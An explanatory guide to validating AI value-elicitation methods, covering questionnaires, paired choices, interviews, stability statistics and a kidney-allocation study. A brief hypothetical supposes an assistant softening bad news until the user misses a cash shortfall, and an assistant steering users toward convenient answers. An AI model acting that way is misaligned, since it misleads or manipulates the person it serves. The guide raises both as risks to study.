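# How to test whether a value elicitation method captured people's real values

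## What value elicitation is and why it needs checking

Value elicitation means finding out what people care about, by asking them or watching what they choose, and turning the results into a statement that someone else can use. Psychologists and survey researchers have done this for decades, and AI developers took it up more recently. An AI system that gives advice or helps decide which patient receives a kidney has to favour some considerations over others, and its developers want that choice to reflect what the people affected really value.

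Here, a value is something a person treats as important across many situations and uses as a standard for choosing. *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations* (Schwartz, 2003) lists six features of values on which theorists broadly agree. Values are beliefs tied to feeling. They refer to desirable goals, apply beyond particular actions and situations, and serve as standards for judging actions, policies and people. Each person ranks them by importance, and when several values are at stake, their relative importance guides what the person does. Values differ from attitudes and norms because they apply across situations. Honesty, for example, can matter at work, in sport and at home, while an attitude to a particular tax concerns only that tax.

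A preference is narrower still. It is a person's ranking of particular options at a particular time, and the same preference can come from very different values. Schwartz gives the example of someone who picks free speech as the country's most important goal. That person may be tolerant and open-minded, or may belong to an intolerant fringe group that fears the government.

An elicitation method turns people's answers, choices or conversations into a description of their values. The description for one person is called a value profile and may consist of scores, weights or text.

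### One person, four methods

Ruth runs a small bakery and lets an AI assistant read her accounts. In March the assistant works out that the bakery will run out of cash by July. It could open with the date and the figure, or begin with February's good sales and work round to the problem, or wait until she asks. Which of these is right depends on what Ruth values. (Ruth and her answers are fictional; the methods are real.)

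The first way to find out is a questionnaire, such as Schwartz's widely used Portrait Values Questionnaire. Ruth reads short descriptions of a fictitious woman, such as "It is important to her never to annoy anyone", and rates how much the woman resembles her on a six-step scale from "not like me at all" to "very much like me". The design assumes that people who have never put their values into words can still recognise them in somebody else, as Schwartz (2021) explains in *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction*. The current version has 57 descriptions, and nine people in ten finish it in four to eight minutes.

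The questionnaire has three descriptions for each of 19 values. *Social Construction of the Value–Behavior Relation* explains the usual scoring. Researchers average a person's three answers for a value, then subtract that person's mean across the whole questionnaire, because some people mark nearly everything high. If Ruth answers 5, 5 and 4 on the descriptions about not upsetting others, her average for that value is 4.67. If her overall mean is 4.2, her centred score is +0.47, so she rates this value somewhat above her overall mean. Some researchers criticise this centring, so the paper also repeats its tests with the raw scores.

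The questionnaire is based on a theory of how values relate. Schwartz derived ten basic values from three requirements of human life: the needs of the body, the need to coordinate with other people, and the survival and welfare of groups. He arranged the ten in a circle. Neighbouring values share a motivation, so one action can serve both, while values on opposite sides conflict. The circle has two axes. One runs from openness to change (for example, self-direction) to conservation (tradition, security), and the other from self-enhancement (power, achievement) to self-transcendence (concern for the welfare of others). Since the circle is a continuum, the boundaries between values are arbitrary, and in *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values*, Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues (2012) divided it into the 19 narrower values. They split conformity, for instance, into obeying rules and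 not upsetting other people. The narrower values are harder to measure. In *Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups*, Schwartz and Cieciuch report that the questionnaire measured 15 of the 19 reliably in the vast majority of groups.

Honesty has no scale of its own on Schwartz's circle. He places it under benevolence, alongside being helpful, forgiving, loyal and responsible. Not upsetting people falls under conformity, which is next to benevolence on the circle. The theory treats the two as related motives, and over a whole life they may well be, but they conflict when there is bad news to give. Ruth could score high on both, and her assistant still wouldn't know which to put first. The items also deliberately name no situation, and Schwartz grants that a person's priorities in a given setting may vary around the general ones. Researchers who want to know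 about one setting can rewrite the instructions to ask about it.

Repeated choices go straight at the conflict. Ruth sees two possible messages and picks one, then sees another pair, and so on for dozens of pairs. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, did this with kidney transplants: participants read about pairs of fictional patients who differed in such features as years of life gained and number of dependents, and chose which of the two should get the only kidney. A standard statistical tool, the Bradley–Terry model, then finds the weights on those features that best reproduce a person's choices. For Ruth, with messages that vary in plainness and in comfort, it would look like this:

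log [P(A) / P(B)] = w₁ × (plainness of A − plainness of B) + w₂ × (comfort of A − comfort of B)

P(A) is the probability that Ruth picks message A. Suppose the fit gives w₁ = 0.8 and w₂ = 0.5, and that A is one step plainer than B while B is two steps more comforting. The right-hand side is then 0.8 − 1.0 = −0.2, which gives a 45 per cent chance that Ruth picks A. The two weights are her profile. They quantify the trade-off that the questionnaire left open, but only for the features the researcher varied. If Ruth cares most about hearing early, but the two messages in every pair had the same timing, the weights won't reflect that. The weights are also estimated from her preferences among messages, so calling them her values is a further claim that needs its own support.

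A third method is to have a chatbot interview people. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) have a language model ask people about a concrete request, such as a parent asking how to handle disobedient children, and write up what matters to them as short texts called values cards. They define values as criteria for choosing that are not merely instrumental. For example, someone picking a restaurant for a reunion with an old friend may want a place that is open and quiet enough for a real talk. Both are criteria, but only the quiet touches on something the person cherishes. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman think single words such as "justice" have too little substance to shape what a model does.

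In Ruth's interview, the chatbot might ask when someone last gave her bad news well. She remembers a landlord who told her six months in advance that he was selling the building. The card might then read, "Can I tell her while she still has time to act?" This fits her case far better than a score for conformity, and it includes the timing that the paired messages missed. But the wording is the model's, and it is based on the one episode Ruth recalled.

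In the fourth method, a language model infers Ruth's values from her ordinary conversations with the assistant, without asking her anything. Yun, Su and Wang (2026) tried this in *AI and My Values* with 20 people who had texted a chatbot for a month. Their system mapped the topics each person had raised and the feeling attached to each topic, and predicted the person's answers to Schwartz's questionnaire. Ruth might complain that her accountant hid a loss on page nine, which suggests that she values frankness. She might then ask the assistant to soften a message to her sister, which suggests that she values gentleness, or only that her sister is going through a hard time. The conversations also cover only what happened to come up, so they may not reveal a value that nothing tested in the past month.

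### No standard to check against

People can check a thermometer by comparing it with a better one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* gives the example of physicists calibrating a mercury thermometer against a gas thermometer, which works on a different principle. Temperature also has an official unit, the kelvin, which metrologists now define by fixing the value of a physical constant. Ruth's wish for candour has no unit or reference instrument, so a measurement of it can't be checked in the same way.

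Asking Ruth whether she values candour is itself an elicitation method, a questionnaire with one item, so her answer needs checking too. Schwartz concedes that self-reports might be largely lip service, and his remedy is to see whether they relate to behaviour. Behaviour helps, but it can't serve as the standard either, because most actions bear on several values at once. Going to church may express tradition, conformity, security and benevolence while working against hedonism and stimulation. The reason for an action can also be unclear. If Ruth leaves a letter from the bank unopened for a week, she may dread bad news, or she may already know what is in it. Yun and colleagues list the fact that a person's values are not directly observable among the open difficulties of fitting AI to individuals. Anything used to check an elicited value is therefore another measurement with faults of its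 own.

Value elicitation faces a problem that thermometry once faced. Early investigators had to decide which thermometer fluid to trust, but they couldn't apply a theory of temperature to real objects until they had chosen an instrument. Philosophers call this the problem of coordination. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it was solved gradually. People used a rough sense of hot and cold to build crude instruments, then used those instruments to refine the concept of temperature, which led to better instruments. *The Problem of Coordination and the Pursuit of Structural Constraints in Psychology* argues that psychology has progressed slowly partly because psychologists have failed to acknowledge this problem. The precedent is somewhat encouraging, but values may differ fundamentally from temperature. On one view, people partly construct their values as they answer questions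 about them, whereas a piece of iron has a temperature whether or not anyone measures it.

The remaining option is to build a case from indirect evidence. Bradburn, Cartwright and Fuller (2016) write that validating a measure includes showing good reason to expect that its readings indicate what they are meant to indicate, with acceptable accuracy.

### A method can be reliable and wrong

Reliability is how consistently a measurement gives the same result when nothing relevant has changed. Validity is how well the measurement supports the claim people draw from it, and a measurement can easily be reliable without being valid.

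Suppose, for this example, that we could know exactly what Ruth values. On a scale from 0 (soften everything) to 10 (say it straight), her true position is 8. She fills in a short questionnaire on five Mondays in a row and scores 3.9, 4.1, 4.0, 3.9 and 4.1. On the same days she talks to an interviewer, who rates her 6, 10, 7, 9 and 8.

The questionnaire is far more reliable than the interviewer because its readings never differ by more than 0.2, while the interviewer's ratings vary by four points. But the questionnaire's readings average 4.0, and Ruth is at 8. The interviewer's ratings average exactly 8, and even the worst is off by only 2, while the questionnaire's best reading is off by 3.9. Perhaps the questionnaire's items are about how Ruth speaks to other people. She is gentle with others but doesn't want that gentleness herself, so the questionnaire would measure her manners precisely,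 but the result would be mislabelled "desired candour". Asking again won't help, because averaging *n* independent readings shrinks random error by a factor of √*n* but leaves a constant error unchanged.

In real life nobody has the 8. We would see only one steady row of numbers and one jumpy row, and the method that produced the steady row would look better. A good statistical fit would not expose the mistake either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a good fit between answers and a model does not yet determine what the questionnaire measures. It also quotes a strict definition of validity from the psychometrician Denny Borsboom, which requires that the attribute exist and that variations in it cause the variations in the readings. Ruth's questionnaire fails the causal condition because her readings would change with her manners but not with how much frankness she wants.

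Unreliable methods are still a problem. Boerstler and colleagues point out that moral preference surveys for AI almost always question each person only once. An assistant that relied on a single interview would have put Ruth at 6 if it used the first Monday's answer and at 10 if it used the second's.

### The five tests

Indirect evidence about a profile can come from five tests, each of which answers a different question.

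- Stability: does the same person get the same profile on a second occasion, when nothing relevant has changed?
- Prediction: does the profile forecast choices that played no part in building it?
- Endorsement: does the person, on seeing the profile, judge that it states what they care about?
- Agreement across methods: do different procedures, applied to the same person, return compatible profiles?
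- Legitimacy ratings: do participants or the wider public judge the process fair and its result acceptable as a basis for decisions?

Ruth's questionnaire answers are steady, so they would easily pass the stability test. But they probably wouldn't predict her choice the first time she had to pick between a blunt message and a padded one.

### When the profile is wrong

An error in an academic survey does limited damage. If a study places some people too high on a value and others too low, the mistakes tend to cancel out in the average, which is often all the researchers wanted. But an assistant acts on one person's profile, so it applies Ruth's wrong score to the cash forecast in March, the bad hygiene report in May and every later piece of unwelcome news. Yun and colleagues observe that memory and representations of the user are already core parts of many commercial chatbots, and warn that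 the risk of agents misrepresenting people's values grows as users hand over more of their decisions and correspondence.

Elicitation errors can also affect many people at once. Developers can combine many profiles of elicited values into an alignment target, which they then train an AI model to follow. Klingefjord and colleagues built one from interviews with 500 Americans. Random mistakes in single profiles may cancel out at that scale, but a bias in the method itself remains in the target, and the trained model then applies it to every user, including the great majority whom nobody interviewed. In the kidney case, a tool that had learned the wrong weights would favour the wrong patients, by the standards of the people its makers consulted, each time a kidney became available.

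Some of these errors are also hard for their victims to notice. If the assistant softens its March message so much that Ruth mistakes July for a slow month, she doesn't know what it left out, so she has no reason to complain about its tone. A system that infers values from the chat log could then treat her friendly replies as evidence that she likes her news softened.

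## Stating what the method is claimed to capture

Suppose the assistant's developer has shown Ruth her pairs of messages and now has her two weights, 0.8 for plainness and 0.5 for comfort. Before testing the weights, the developer has to write down a target claim, which states what they should show about her. "These are Ruth's values" is too vague, because nobody could tell which result would count against it. If she picks a padded message next week, the weights have failed to predict that choice, but they may still be an accurate record of what she thinks is right, since people don't always choose what they think is right.

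Developers should state what they want to measure before they choose a method. Lane (1999), in *Validity Evidence for Assessments*, repeats the testing theorist Samuel Messick's advice to begin validation with the attribute to be measured and then look for an instrument. A developer who starts from a chat log and decides later what it measured can fit the claim to whatever the log supports.

The claim also determines which considerations should influence the answer. Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1992), in *Valuing Environmental Resources*, discuss contingent valuation, a survey method in which economists ask people what they would pay for something without a market price, such as a cleaner lake. They conjecture that the sum people would pay to restore a habitat depends heavily on whether nature or a detested chemical company did the damage. If the survey is meant to forecast a public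 vote on funding, the figure should include the effect of that resentment, because it will move votes, but if the figure is for a damages case, it must exclude blame, which is legally irrelevant.

### Four kinds of target claim

The most modest claim is a report claim, which covers only what the person would say now. For example, if someone asked Ruth this afternoon, she would say that she wants to be told bad news directly. A report claim is often all a pollster needs.

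A choice claim is about how the person is disposed to choose, which she needn't know herself. Ruth may say she wants bad news delivered directly and still pick the gentler message four times in five. The report claim would then be true, but anyone who inferred her choices from it would be wrong.

A considered claim states what the person would stand by after thinking it over. Ruth might change her mind once she saw that a softened message in March could leave her weeks less to cut orders or talk to the bank. To make this claim testable, the developer has to specify how long she thinks, which facts she has and who helps her. First answers and considered ones can differ a good deal. *Eliciting public values for complex policy decisions* describes two forums on West German energy policy that elicited citizens' values both informally and with a formal model that scores options on several dimensions.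 The two sets of values conflicted substantially, and participants were eager to resolve the inconsistencies, so a researcher who recorded only their intuitive judgements would have captured views they still wanted to work on.

A group claim is about what a group can fairly be taken to want, and it depends on the rule for combining people's preferences as well as on the preferences themselves. Suppose five bakery owners use the same assistant. Three prefer plain messages by one point each, and two prefer gentle ones by three points each. A vote favours plain messages three to two, but adding up the points favours gentle ones six to three. Knowing everything about the five owners wouldn't settle which rule is fair. Even if every interview was accurate, the alignment target that Klingefjord and colleagues built from 500 interviews needs a group claim of this kind.

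Each of these claims also needs a scope. A developer can test a claim limited to "messages about the bakery's finances, over the next year", and that claim doesn't commit the assistant to being blunt about Ruth's sister.

### What "real values" can mean

Psychologists disagree about whether people's values exist before a researcher asks about them. Slovic, in *The Construction of Preference*, illustrates this with a story from Amos Tversky and Richard Thaler about three baseball umpires. The first calls pitches as he sees them, and the second calls them as they are. The third says "They ain't nothing till I call them," which corresponds to the view that people form their values in the process of being asked.

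The umpire who calls them as he sees them represents the view that values exist the way body temperature does, and that people report them as best they can, perhaps with bias. On this view, Ruth's real value is a state she is in regardless of what anyone asks her, such as the 8 on the imaginary scale of candour. Validating a method therefore means looking for error in what people report.

Calling them as they are corresponds to knowing one's values directly, the way one knows the multiplication table. Ruth's sincere answer would then state her real value. She could still lie or misread the question, but a developer who ruled out both would have little left to check.

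On the remaining view, people often construct their values as they answer. Ruth has no fixed weight for candour until someone asks for one, and she then puts it together from what she remembers and what the question brings to mind. If so, her "real value" can only mean either an answer she reached in a good way or the feelings she built her answer from.

Slovic sides with this constructive view, chiefly because people often reverse their ranking of the same options when the researcher changes the form of the question. But he applies it to choices that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as jobs, homes and surgical treatments. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff, who worked on the problem with Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein, similarly argues that people facing complex, unfamiliar issues may have no well-formed values to report. *Measuring Labile Values* adds that in such cases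 the elicitation procedure may itself be a major factor in shaping the values. Gregory and colleagues place goods on a continuum of market experience. People know roughly what groceries are worth to them in money, and they know it less well for cars and homes. For wilderness or endangered species, the link between value and money may not exist.

A person can also have settled views about how serious different harms are relative to each other, but no settled dollar value for them. Gregory and colleagues recount an experiment in which people judged how serious a death from a given cause was for society, as a multiple of a standard loss. The standard was $1,000,000 for one group and $10,000 for another. The average multiplier for a death from alcohol was 0.91 in the first group and 0.89 in the second, or $910,000 and $8,900. Across 34 causes of death, the two groups' average multipliers correlated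 at 0.94. The groups agreed closely on which deaths were worse, and by what proportion, but the dollar values they implied differed about a hundredfold. Gregory and colleagues allow for other explanations, but read the result as a sign that people held firm views about seriousness and had no sum of money in mind.

Similarly, Ruth could be sure that candour matters more to her than comfort and still have no fixed rate at which she would trade one for the other. A claim about the ranking would then describe something she held before the survey, while the figures 0.8 and 0.5 would be partly a product of the survey itself.

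People with settled values may still answer a different question from the one the researcher asked. Fischhoff, Welch and Frederick, in *Construal Processes in Preference Assessment*, point out that people add details to a sparse survey question to make it real enough to answer, and ignore details when a real choice has too many to handle. Ruth might picture the padded message coming from her accountant, whom she no longer trusts, and her choice would then reflect her opinion of him.

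### How a constructed value can go wrong

Payne, Bettman and Schkade (1999) argue in *Measuring Constructed Preferences* that if people construct their preferences, measuring them is closer to architecture, which builds something, than to archaeology, which uncovers what is already there. Gregory and colleagues had drawn the same contrast earlier, and wanted survey designers to work towards "a defensible expression of value".

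An elicitor who helps people construct their values, as an architect would, can do it badly even if there are no existing values to misdescribe. Payne and colleagues call for a "building code" that identifies faults in the way people construct preferences and gives guidelines for reducing them. *Measuring Labile Values* lists three kinds of damage an elicitor can do: random error, systematic error and unduly extreme judgements. A chatbot could push Ruth to an extreme judgement by dwelling on her helpful landlord until she demanded bluntness in everything.

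Gregory and colleagues propose criteria for judging the process directly. The method should cover every dimension that matters to people, which requires prior research to identify them. Ruth's message pairs fail this criterion because they left out timing. The method should also keep refusals low. In one study of air quality, 35 per cent of respondents refused to name a sum or offered nothing, although they placed a high value on the improvement on other scales. Their responses were a poor record of what they cared about, on any theory of where values come from.

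*In Search of Value Literacy* argues that neutral, direct questions are poorly suited to ethical values, and found that stories and images helped people express a broader range of environmental values. This is a reason to interview Ruth, at least to find out what to ask about.

Some results are bad regardless of the process. Gregory and colleagues cite a study in which Toronto residents would pay almost as much to maintain fishing in the lakes of one small area of Ontario as in all the province's lakes. A government that used those sums to set a budget would get very different totals depending on how it divided the province into areas.

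Slovic also discusses the philosopher Douglas MacLean's observation that if patients form their preferences while a doctor explains the options, the doctor is helping to form them. MacLean wanted doctors to do this consciously and without dominating the patient. An assistant that interviews Ruth about bad news and then delivers it has the same influence over her, and the same incentive to steer her towards answers that are easy to act on.

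For Slovic, truth "ultimately resides in the process". If so, two careful procedures could leave Ruth with two different answers, and there might be no further fact about which one is hers. On this constructive view, the developer can still claim, and test, that Ruth would stand by a given answer after a given procedure, but the claim has to include the procedure.

### Two accounts of validity

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, defend the strict definition that Ruth's questionnaire failed earlier, under which a test is valid only if a real attribute causes the variations in its readings. Correlation is not enough, as an example in Borsboom's doctoral thesis, *Conceptual Issues in Psychological Measurement*, shows. Height and weight correlate at about 0.80 in the general population, but bathroom scales don't measure height. Borsboom treats validity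 as a property that a test either has or lacks, and validation as the process of finding out whether the test has it.

By this standard, the erratic interviewer's ratings of Ruth are imprecise but valid, provided that her wish for candour is what causes them to change.

This account makes it hard to claim that a method validly measures constructed values. If the question produces Ruth's wish for candour, that wish didn't exist beforehand to cause her answer, and Borsboom doesn't see why the question of validity should apply where nothing real corresponds to the attribute. One could reply that the feelings she draws on are real and cause her answer, but then the method measures those feelings, and the weight of 0.8 needs some other defence.

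Borsboom's causal claim is also about differences between people. He holds that differences in intelligence can cause differences in IQ scores, and that this doesn't require any one person's intelligence to cause that person's score. A questionnaire could therefore be valid for ranking bakers by how much they value candour without showing the assistant how that value works in Ruth.

The rival account applies validity to what people conclude from scores and do with them. Messick defined it as a judgement of how well evidence and theory support these inferences and actions. In *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, he includes the social consequences of using a score. The definition of validity as support for a claim and the wording Lane quotes from the 1999 edition of the American testing standards both belong to this tradition.

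Michael Kane developed the idea into a procedure, the argument-based approach, which he sets out in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (2013). The researcher spells out every inference that leads from a person's answers to a decision about that person, and then asks how plausible each one is. Kane does not count an interpretation as valid if it is poorly defined or involves doubtful inferences. For Ruth's message pairs, the argument would run like this:

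1. Her picks support the two weights. This requires that she understood the messages and that the model fits her choices.
2. The weights hold for pairs she hasn't seen.
3. Her choices between invented messages on a screen match what she would want when the money is her own.
4. Given all this, the assistant should write to her accordingly.

Accurately predicting further survey choices would strengthen the second step but do little for the third. Measurement alone can't establish the fourth. Even if Ruth reliably picks padded messages, that may not justify padding the news that her bakery will run out of cash.

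Borsboom objects that an interpretation of test scores can be valid even when the test is worthless. He invents a test that only tells people to write down a number between 70 and 130, and he interprets the scores as measuring no psychological attribute. The evidence supports this interpretation, so it is valid, even though the test measures nothing. He also thinks Messick uses the one word "validity" for aims that can conflict. For example, an employer may be unable to have an unbiased test, the best possible predictions and a single pass mark for every ethnic group all at once. Cizek, in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, similarly complains that "validity" has come to refer to two incompatible concerns, support for what a score means and support for using it.

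For elicited values, Kane's approach is still the better frame, because Borsboom's definition can't accommodate claims about groups. Borsboom's own discussion of socioeconomic status shows why. Researchers compute it as a weighted sum of things like salary, education and neighbourhood, which they choose by convention and usefulness. He calls this indexing. What the five bakery owners want as a group is also an index, because it changes with the rule for combining their views. But the argument should include Borsboom's causal question whenever a developer claims that Ruth held a value before anyone asked. Otherwise, the inferences could look sound even if the questionnaire they started from was about her manners rather than her values.

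### Matching the tests to the claim

Once the claim is written down, a developer can work out which of the five tests apply to it. In the table, a test is necessary if a clear failure would refute the claim, though passing alone would not prove it. A supporting test can raise or lower confidence in the claim but can't settle whether it is true. A test is irrelevant if the claim could be true whatever the result.

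| Test | Report claim: what she would say now | Choice claim: how she is disposed to choose | Considered claim: what she would stand by | Group claim: what the group can fairly be taken to want |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability | Supporting. A quick repeat can expose a slip, but a change next month doesn't matter. | Necessary. A disposition lasts, so a profile that changes at random can't describe one. | Supporting. Her answer should hold once she has thought, but she may change it for a good reason. | Supporting. Individuals can change their answers while the group's total hardly moves. |
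| Prediction | Irrelevant. She may say one thing and choose another. | Necessary. The claim is itself a forecast of her choices. | Supporting. Choices that fit add confidence, but habit or haste can explain those that don't. | Supporting. Members' choices can confirm their profiles, but can't show which combining rule is fair. |
| Endorsement | Necessary. If she rejects the profile on sight, it isn't what she would say now. | Irrelevant. She judges what she cares about, which may differ from what she picks. | Necessary. If she rejects the profile after due thought, she doesn't stand by it. | Supporting. Members should accept their own profiles, but some may dislike a fair overall result. |
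| Agreement across methods | Supporting. Another wording should draw a similar answer, but her choices needn't match it. | Supporting. Agreement suggests that the pattern isn't a product of one task. | Supporting. If two careful procedures agree, it is less likely that either one created the answer. | Supporting. If reasonable methods disagree, the organisers' choice of method may have decided the result. |
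| Legitimacy ratings | Irrelevant. Her view of the process doesn't alter what she would say. | Irrelevant. She can think a survey unfair and still choose as it predicts. | Supporting. If she felt pushed, she has a reason to doubt where she ended up. | Necessary. The claim is partly about fairness, so broad rejection of the process by those affected defeats it. |

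## Testing stability by asking again

Ruth's two weights, 0.8 for plainness and 0.5 for comfort, came from one session in March. If they describe how she tends to choose, a second session should produce about the same weights. The value of this test depends on what the developer repeats, how much time Ruth has to forget her first answers, and how the developer scores the agreement between the two sessions.

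### What to repeat

The most direct comparison is between single answers, checking whether Ruth picks the same message when she sees the same pair twice. But you can't learn much about one person from a handful of pairs. If Ruth would pick the same message both times on 85 per cent of pairs in the long run, the standard error of the share observed over *n* pairs is √(0.85 × 0.15 / *n*), which is about 15 percentage points with six pairs and nearly 5 with sixty.

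Comparing fitted weights uses all of Ruth's answers, including those to pairs she saw only once. But the size of Bradley–Terry weights depends on how consistently a person answers as well as on what she cares about. Suppose the second sitting gives weights of 0.4 for plainness and 0.25 for comfort, half what the first sitting gave. Plainness still counts for 1.6 times as much as comfort, so Ruth is making the same trade-off but answering less consistently. The developer should compare the ratio of the weights, or rescale both sets to the same length before comparing them.

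The developer can also use each of the two profiles to predict Ruth's choice for thousands of possible pairs, then count how often the predictions match. This comparison is closest to what matters in use, because the mismatches show how often the assistant would act differently depending on which sitting it relied on. For a text profile such as a values card, readers have to judge whether two cards mean the same thing, without knowing who wrote them. They should also judge pairs of cards from different people, because many people's cards will look alike anyway.

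### How long to wait and how to hide the repeats

The gap should be long enough for Ruth to forget her answers and short enough that nothing relevant happens to her. Researchers have mostly used gaps measured in days. Boerstler and colleagues, who ran the kidney study, scheduled ten sessions over two weeks. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) left about 45 hours on average between sessions in *Moral Change or Noise?*, a larger study of the same kind. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) waited six to eight days in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*. These gaps are too short to support a claim about Ruth's wishes "over the next year", which needs a long gap as well as a short one. Using both also helps to tell noise from change.

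People who recognise a question may repeat their old answer to look consistent. Boerstler and colleagues hid six repeated pairs among the 60 in each session, and shuffled the order of the features and which patient appeared on the left. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong used short stories, so they changed the characters' names but kept gender, ethnicity and length the same.

Rewording the question is riskier. In *Moral framing effects within subjects*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021) tested the same people for four types of framing effect and concluded that the results strengthen the case against the reliability of some moral judgements. A new answer to a reworded question may therefore be due to the wording. Changing the task is riskier still. In *Moral preference reversals*, Landy, Lemli and colleagues found across six studies that the reversals of ranking Slovic described also occur when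 people judge which of two actions is more moral. A developer who shows Ruth pairs in March and rating scales in April is comparing methods rather than testing whether her answers are stable.

Questionnaires can avoid repeating items by using parallel forms, which are different items meant to measure the same thing. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, divided the 57 descriptions in Schwartz's questionnaire into three blocks of 19, each with one description per value. They first gave all three blocks to 100 people and confirmed that the blocks gave equivalent scores for the four broad groups of values at the ends of Schwartz's two axes. They didn't try to score the 19 narrow values from single items.

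### Which statistic to use

The simplest statistic is the share of identical answers, but it is easy to misread. Suppose Ruth has a definite preference on every pair, and each time she answers there is a probability *e* that she gives the wrong answer by accident. Her two answers agree if both are right or both are wrong:

P(agree) = (1 − e)² + e² = 1 − 2e(1 − e)

If each answer has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong, the chance that both are right is 0.81 and the chance that both are wrong is 0.01, so the two answers agree 82 per cent of the time. An agreement rate of 82 per cent therefore implies that 10 per cent of a person's answers were mistakes. That is a little over half the 18 per cent disagreement rate, because a mistake in either answer can make the two disagree. The agreement rate is also the basis of the retest ceiling used to judge predictions.

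Some agreement happens by chance, and Cohen's kappa corrects for it:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ), where pₑ = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

Here pₒ is the observed share of identical answers, pₑ is the share expected by chance, and p₁ and p₂ are how often Ruth picked the plainer message in each sitting. If she picked it half the time in both, pₑ is 0.5, and 88 per cent agreement gives a kappa of 0.76. If she picked it 90 per cent of the time in both, pₑ is 0.82, and the same 88 per cent agreement gives a kappa of only 0.33. Most of the agreement then comes from her general liking for plain messages, so the repeats are little help in telling which exceptions she meant.

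For numerical scores, the usual statistic is the intraclass correlation, or ICC. It is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between people:

ICC = σ²(between people) / [σ²(between people) + σ²(within a person)]

With *k* sessions per person, a common estimate of the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) is (MSB − MSW) / [MSB + (*k* − 1)MSW], where MSB and MSW are the between-person and within-person mean squares from an analysis of variance. Suppose the candour scores of the assistant's customers have a variance of 1.0 between people and 0.25 between sessions for each person. The ICC is then 0.80. Among bakers who nearly all like candour, the variance between people might also be 0.25, and the ICC would drop to 0.50 even though each baker's scores were as steady as before. The ICC therefore shows how well the scores distinguish between people. Ruth's assistant serves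 only Ruth, so its developer should also report the within-person standard deviation, here 0.5 points.

Many psychologists instead report an ordinary correlation between scores on the two occasions, which doesn't detect a change that is the same for everyone. If everyone's score rose by one point, the correlation would still be perfect, but this version of the ICC would fall.

Psychometricians often treat a retest correlation above 0.70 as adequate, but Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong point out that this cut-off is only a convention. Published figures for moral measures vary a lot. They cite 0.44 for one interview that scores people's moral reasoning. For the widely used Moral Foundations Questionnaire, one team obtained correlations of 0.68 to 0.82 across its five scales, and another obtained 0.46 to 0.75. Stability is evidently not a fixed property of a questionnaire, so a developer can't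 rely on a figure from another study.

### Ten sessions of kidney choices

Boerstler and colleagues ran the test with paired choices, which AI researchers often use. Participants recruited online chose which of two patients should get a kidney, 60 times per session for up to ten sessions. In Study One, the patients differed in decades of life gained, child dependents, drinking before diagnosis and serious crimes. In Study Two, they differed in years of life gained, elderly dependents, years on the waiting list, expected working hours and obesity. Each study repeated six pairs, three meant to be easy and three meant to divide people. The researchers analysed only people who had answered at least 300 questions, which left 19 of 30 recruits in Study One and 52 of 82 in Study Two.

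The stability score for a pair is the share of a person's choices that went to the patient they picked more often, so someone who picked the same patient eight times out of ten scores 80 per cent. In Study Two the average was about 99 per cent on each easy pair, and 85.8, 86.4 and 87.9 per cent on the three contested ones. Only five of the 52 people were perfectly stable on all six pairs, and individual scores on contested pairs ranged from 50 to 100 per cent. In Study One only one of the three pairs meant to be controversial really divided people, and stability on it averaged 89.7 per cent. The abstract gives 10 to 18 per cent instability for controversial pairs, but the averages in the paper's tables imply 10 to 14 per cent.

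These scores look better than they are, because someone who answered the same question ten times by flipping a coin would score about 62 per cent on average. That is above 50 per cent because the score counts whichever answer came up more often, and ten flips rarely split evenly. The number of heads is on average 1.23 away from five, which gives a score of (5 + 1.23) / 10. Study Two showed each repeated pair twice per session, up to 20 times in all, which lowers that average to about 59 per cent. A score of 86 or 87 per cent is therefore about two thirds of the way from coin-flipping to perfect consistency.

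To compare whole patterns of choice, the researchers then fitted a random forest, a machine-learning model that can capture non-linear rules, to each person's choices in each session. They used each model to predict the choice for every possible pair of patients. In Study Two, predictions for the same person from different sessions matched on 79.6 per cent of pairs on average, compared with 73.4 per cent for different people.

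Even a perfectly consistent person wouldn't reach 100 per cent, because 60 answers are too few to determine a rule exactly. To measure this effect, Boerstler and colleagues simulated participants who always applied one fixed rule: favour the patient who has waited longer, break ties by elderly dependents, then by years gained, and so on. Models fitted to these simulated sessions agreed on 88.6 per cent of pairs. Agreement for real people was nine points lower, and only about six points higher than in a comparison with strangers. Study One gave almost the same results (80.9 per cent for real people, 88.3 for the fixed rule and 75.2 for strangers), and so did simpler linear models.

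Boerstler and colleagues take the nine-point gap as evidence that people changed how they made decisions from one session to the next. That is possible, but the simulated participants never made mistakes or wavered on close calls. A real person with constant weights and somewhat erratic answers would also fall short of 88.6 per cent. The comparison with strangers is also slightly uneven, because the researchers fitted the between-person models to all of a person's sessions but the within-person models to single sessions. Models fitted to less data are noisier and usually agree less. With equal amounts of data, people would probably have resembled themselves more clearly than they resembled strangers.

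Carelessness doesn't explain the instability. If it did, leaving out fast answers should have raised average stability, but it made no significant difference. On the contested pairs, people took longer when they departed from their usual choice, averaging 13.7 seconds rather than 9.1 on one pair. Study Two also asked people to confirm each choice, and for every repeated pair they changed their answer less than 2 per cent of the time.

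The number of differences between the patients didn't explain much either. One easy pair differed on five features, as the contested pairs did, and still had 99 per cent stability. How close the call was for each person explained stability better. The researchers used each person's Bradley–Terry weights to compute a priority score for both patients in a pair. On contested pairs, the further apart the two scores were, the more stable the person was, with a correlation of 0.43. Dropping the close calls would raise the stability score, but it would also remove the pairs that reveal most about a person's trade-offs.

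The samples were small and concentrated in the United States, and more than a third of the recruits in each study completed too few sessions to be included. Those who stayed may have been more patient or careful. The participants were also laypeople with no personal stake, making decisions about invented patients. Doctors or people waiting for a kidney might give more stable answers, or their answers might change for other reasons.

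### Larger samples and other dilemmas

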